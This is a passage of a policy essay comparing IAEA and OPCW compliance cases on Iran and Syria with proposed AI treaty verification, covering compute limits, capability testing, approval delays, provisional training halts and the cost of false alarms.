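Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and they can estimate computation almost as easily. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An inspector who finds a hidden cluster of that size can therefore estimate the largest model it could have trained.

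Capability tests give much less definite results. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions correctly without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide better evidence, but it would probably take months and would need strict safety controls.

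AI evidence has one advantage over evidence from Iran and Syria, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model during training, called a checkpoint. Several teams could run the same test on the same copy years later, which would help settle arguments about whether a result was correct. In the Douma dispute, by contrast, the cylinders no longer existed when the OPCW published its full answer to the dissenting inspectors.

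It would be unclear whether the testers had tried hard enough. Scher and colleagues warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. A finding that a model is safe could therefore become wrong without any change to the model.

#### Private companies and great powers

Most findings under an AI treaty would concern a company rather than a government, which could make them easier to accept. Iran could not blame anyone else for the programme in question because its atomic energy organisation had run it. South Korea could say in 2004 that its scientists had acted without its knowledge, and it corrected the problem without admitting to a policy of concealment. An American or Chinese government could respond to a finding about a company in the same way.

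It would be less willing to do so if it considered the company vital to its economy or army. Scholefield and colleagues also want their treaty to cover military and government-developed models, and in those cases the government itself would be the accused.

Neither Iran nor Syria had a veto of its own in the Security Council. Russia does, which makes a case mentioned by Wasil and colleagues closer to what an AI authority would face. The United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation, because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated", which may have been a fair assessment. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, but it had not faced anything like the attribution reports on Syria.

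#### One secretariat and several institutes

IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments, so ElBaradei could refuse when the United States, a powerful member state, pressed him to use the word "non-compliance". Under similar pressure, the head of the American safety institute would have to refuse their own employer, because a national institute is part of its government.

Having several institutes makes it easier to check results. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. They propose that institutes recognise each other's results. China would then have to accept an American institute's results for an American model, even though distrust between the two countries is a main reason for having a treaty.

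IAEA governors depend on what the secretariat chooses to tell them. The MIRI draft would avoid this problem by having one Technical Body gather the information and pass all of it, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, which would also run their own verification. Each government would also have all the material it needed to contest a finding it disliked.

#### Dependence on the inspected party

Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye workshop for months, and Syria refused to deal with the attribution team at all. Neither refusal led to an automatic penalty. An AI tester depends even more on cooperation, because only the developer can provide the model, its training data and its code.

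Both drafts improve on the older treaties here by letting the technical body refuse a planned training run if it does not get enough access to the data. A developer that stalls would not get approval, whereas Syria could ignore the OPCW team's letters without penalty. This works only for declared projects. To find secret ones, the MIRI draft relies largely on national intelligence services and whistleblowers. American agencies would supply evidence about China and Chinese agencies about the United States, so Iran's complaint about intelligence from hostile states would come up in almost every serious case.

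The whistleblower protection is generous. It includes asylum and cancels any secrecy agreement that would prevent a person from reporting a violation. But it covers only people who report violations or a serious risk of human extinction, so a member of the Technical Body's staff who thought a pause was unjustified would probably not qualify. The articles on inspections and disputes also provide no way to attach such a dissent to a finding.

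### What 27 months would mean

The IAEA's board received its first written report on Iran in June 2003. It found Iran non-compliant about 27 months after that report and referred the case to the Security Council about 32 months after it. Iran's voluntary suspensions had kept the number of running centrifuges almost unchanged, so the evidence on that point was still current when the board acted.

AI developers can change the facts much faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup.

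If a trigger authority had received its first report on the leading models in March 2026 and then moved at the IAEA board's pace in the Iranian case, it would make its determination in June 2028, and the case would reach the body that could act on it in November 2028. The rise from under 1% to 79% took only the first eight months. Eight months into the Iranian case, in February 2004, the determination was still 19 months away.

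ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger. The score also probably rose faster than the models' general ability, because developers may concentrate on a new test once it is public. And the comparison sets a single test against a whole investigation. Even so, a report on March's models would have been badly out of date by November.

Delay would also weaken a limit on computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 27 months, it would fall by a factor of about 12 (3^2.25). A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then allow models as capable as those that had needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ when the inquiry began. The ban on research in the MIRI draft is meant to slow this trend, but it would apply only once the agreement was in force.

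The IAEA's procedure did not require 27 months. Under the same Statute, the board dealt with North Korea in about six weeks because its members broadly agreed. The AI treaty drafts mostly shorten the time for gathering evidence rather than the time for deciding on it. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from the book's treaty, explains in a note that it halves the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for answering a question about compliance. The MIRI draft also sets a five-day limit, and it requires access for a challenge inspection within 24 hours. Those deadlines would have been useful at Kalaye. But after November 2003 most of the delay came from governors who already had the evidence, and the MIRI draft sets no deadline for its council to decide whether a state has broken the agreement.

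The book's draft does more to address this by having its council decide by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance within 24 hours.

### Halting first and investigating afterwards

An authority could avoid some of the harm from delay by stopping a training run while it investigated. The board waited while Iran finished its uranium conversion plant. With a provisional halt, delay would hurt the developer instead of helping it, which would give the developer a reason to hand over evidence quickly. A halt would also preserve the model's state for testing.

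The halt would have to come before training produces a dangerous model, because stopping a training run does not stop people from using a model that already exists, including a checkpoint from the same run. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do catastrophic damage in ordinary use, governments would need to control its use as well as further training.

Automatic consequences also put pressure on the people who write the findings. ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance" partly because he believed that once the board used it, a report to the Security Council was certain to follow. If a finding of "worrisome capabilities" stopped billions of dollars' worth of work the same day, evaluators would have good reason to look for milder words, and companies and governments would lobby them before testing was finished. A trigger that needs less judgement, such as a refusal to provide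 access, would reduce this pressure.

Much would depend on how the halt ended. Under the MIRI draft, a pause lasts until the Technical Body considers it safe to resume training, but either government can cancel it at any time. Under the snapback mechanism for Iran, by contrast, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A treaty could similarly keep a halt in place unless a large majority voted to end it. A rival could then prolong the halt to catch up. A fixed testing period, after which the staff had to publish reasons for any extension, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

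#### The cost of a false alarm

The direct cost of a halt to one company is large but bearable. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3.1 billion. If the chips stay useful for four years, leaving them idle wastes about $65 million a month. The real loss could be smaller, because the owner could use the chips to run existing models, or larger, because this estimate leaves out staff, electricity and lost sales.

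Halting a whole class of training runs would multiply this loss and impose it on companies that had followed every rule. It would also delay any benefits from the new models. If the halt covered only one company, its competitors would overtake it, and its government would suspect that this was the purpose.

Even an accurate test would cause many false alarms if dangerous runs were rare. If 10 of 1,000 training runs were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones would flag 9 dangerous runs and about 50 safe ones. Roughly six alarms in seven would be false. Halting a flagged run could still be right. If a dangerous run would do a thousand times as much harm as an unnecessary halt, and the halt would prevent that harm, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand.

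Governments might not tolerate a sixth false alarm from a body that could halt AI training. The Iranian and Syrian cases offer little guidance on how they would react, because no later evidence has overturned the main findings. The cases suggest only that opponents would use each mistake against the body for years, since critics of the OPCW did so over much smaller problems.

### Are weak agencies poor models?

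One could object that the IAEA and the OPCW are the wrong bodies to study. The UN sanctions on Iran required further votes in the Security Council, and in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, but Syria hardly needed them. An AI treaty with control over chips would work differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, propose building enforcement into the hardware, so that an authority could stop chips from working by revoking a licence. A government that disliked the decision would then have to get it reversed, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can block sanctions just by voting no. Some of that technology is not ready, but if it worked, the veto would matter less.

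The objection holds for the last step but is weaker against the earlier ones, because governments fought hard over findings even when little followed from them. They spent almost two years arguing over whether to call Iran's breaches "non-compliance". Russia opposed the attribution team's mandate and then its budget, years before the OPCW penalised Syria. States would probably fight harder over a finding that could shut down their leading companies.

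A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a country hosting a dangerous AI project could be among its victims, whereas Iran and Syria had nothing to gain from an accurate finding against them. The host government might want the warning, and might even want inspectors to be stricter. Scher and colleagues rely on this incentive when they describe the race to superintelligence as one that everybody loses. But a government has this incentive only if it already believes the danger is real, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt. A government that doubted the danger would see mainly what it would lose by stopping, and would have the same reasons as Iran's and Syria's defenders to question the evidence.
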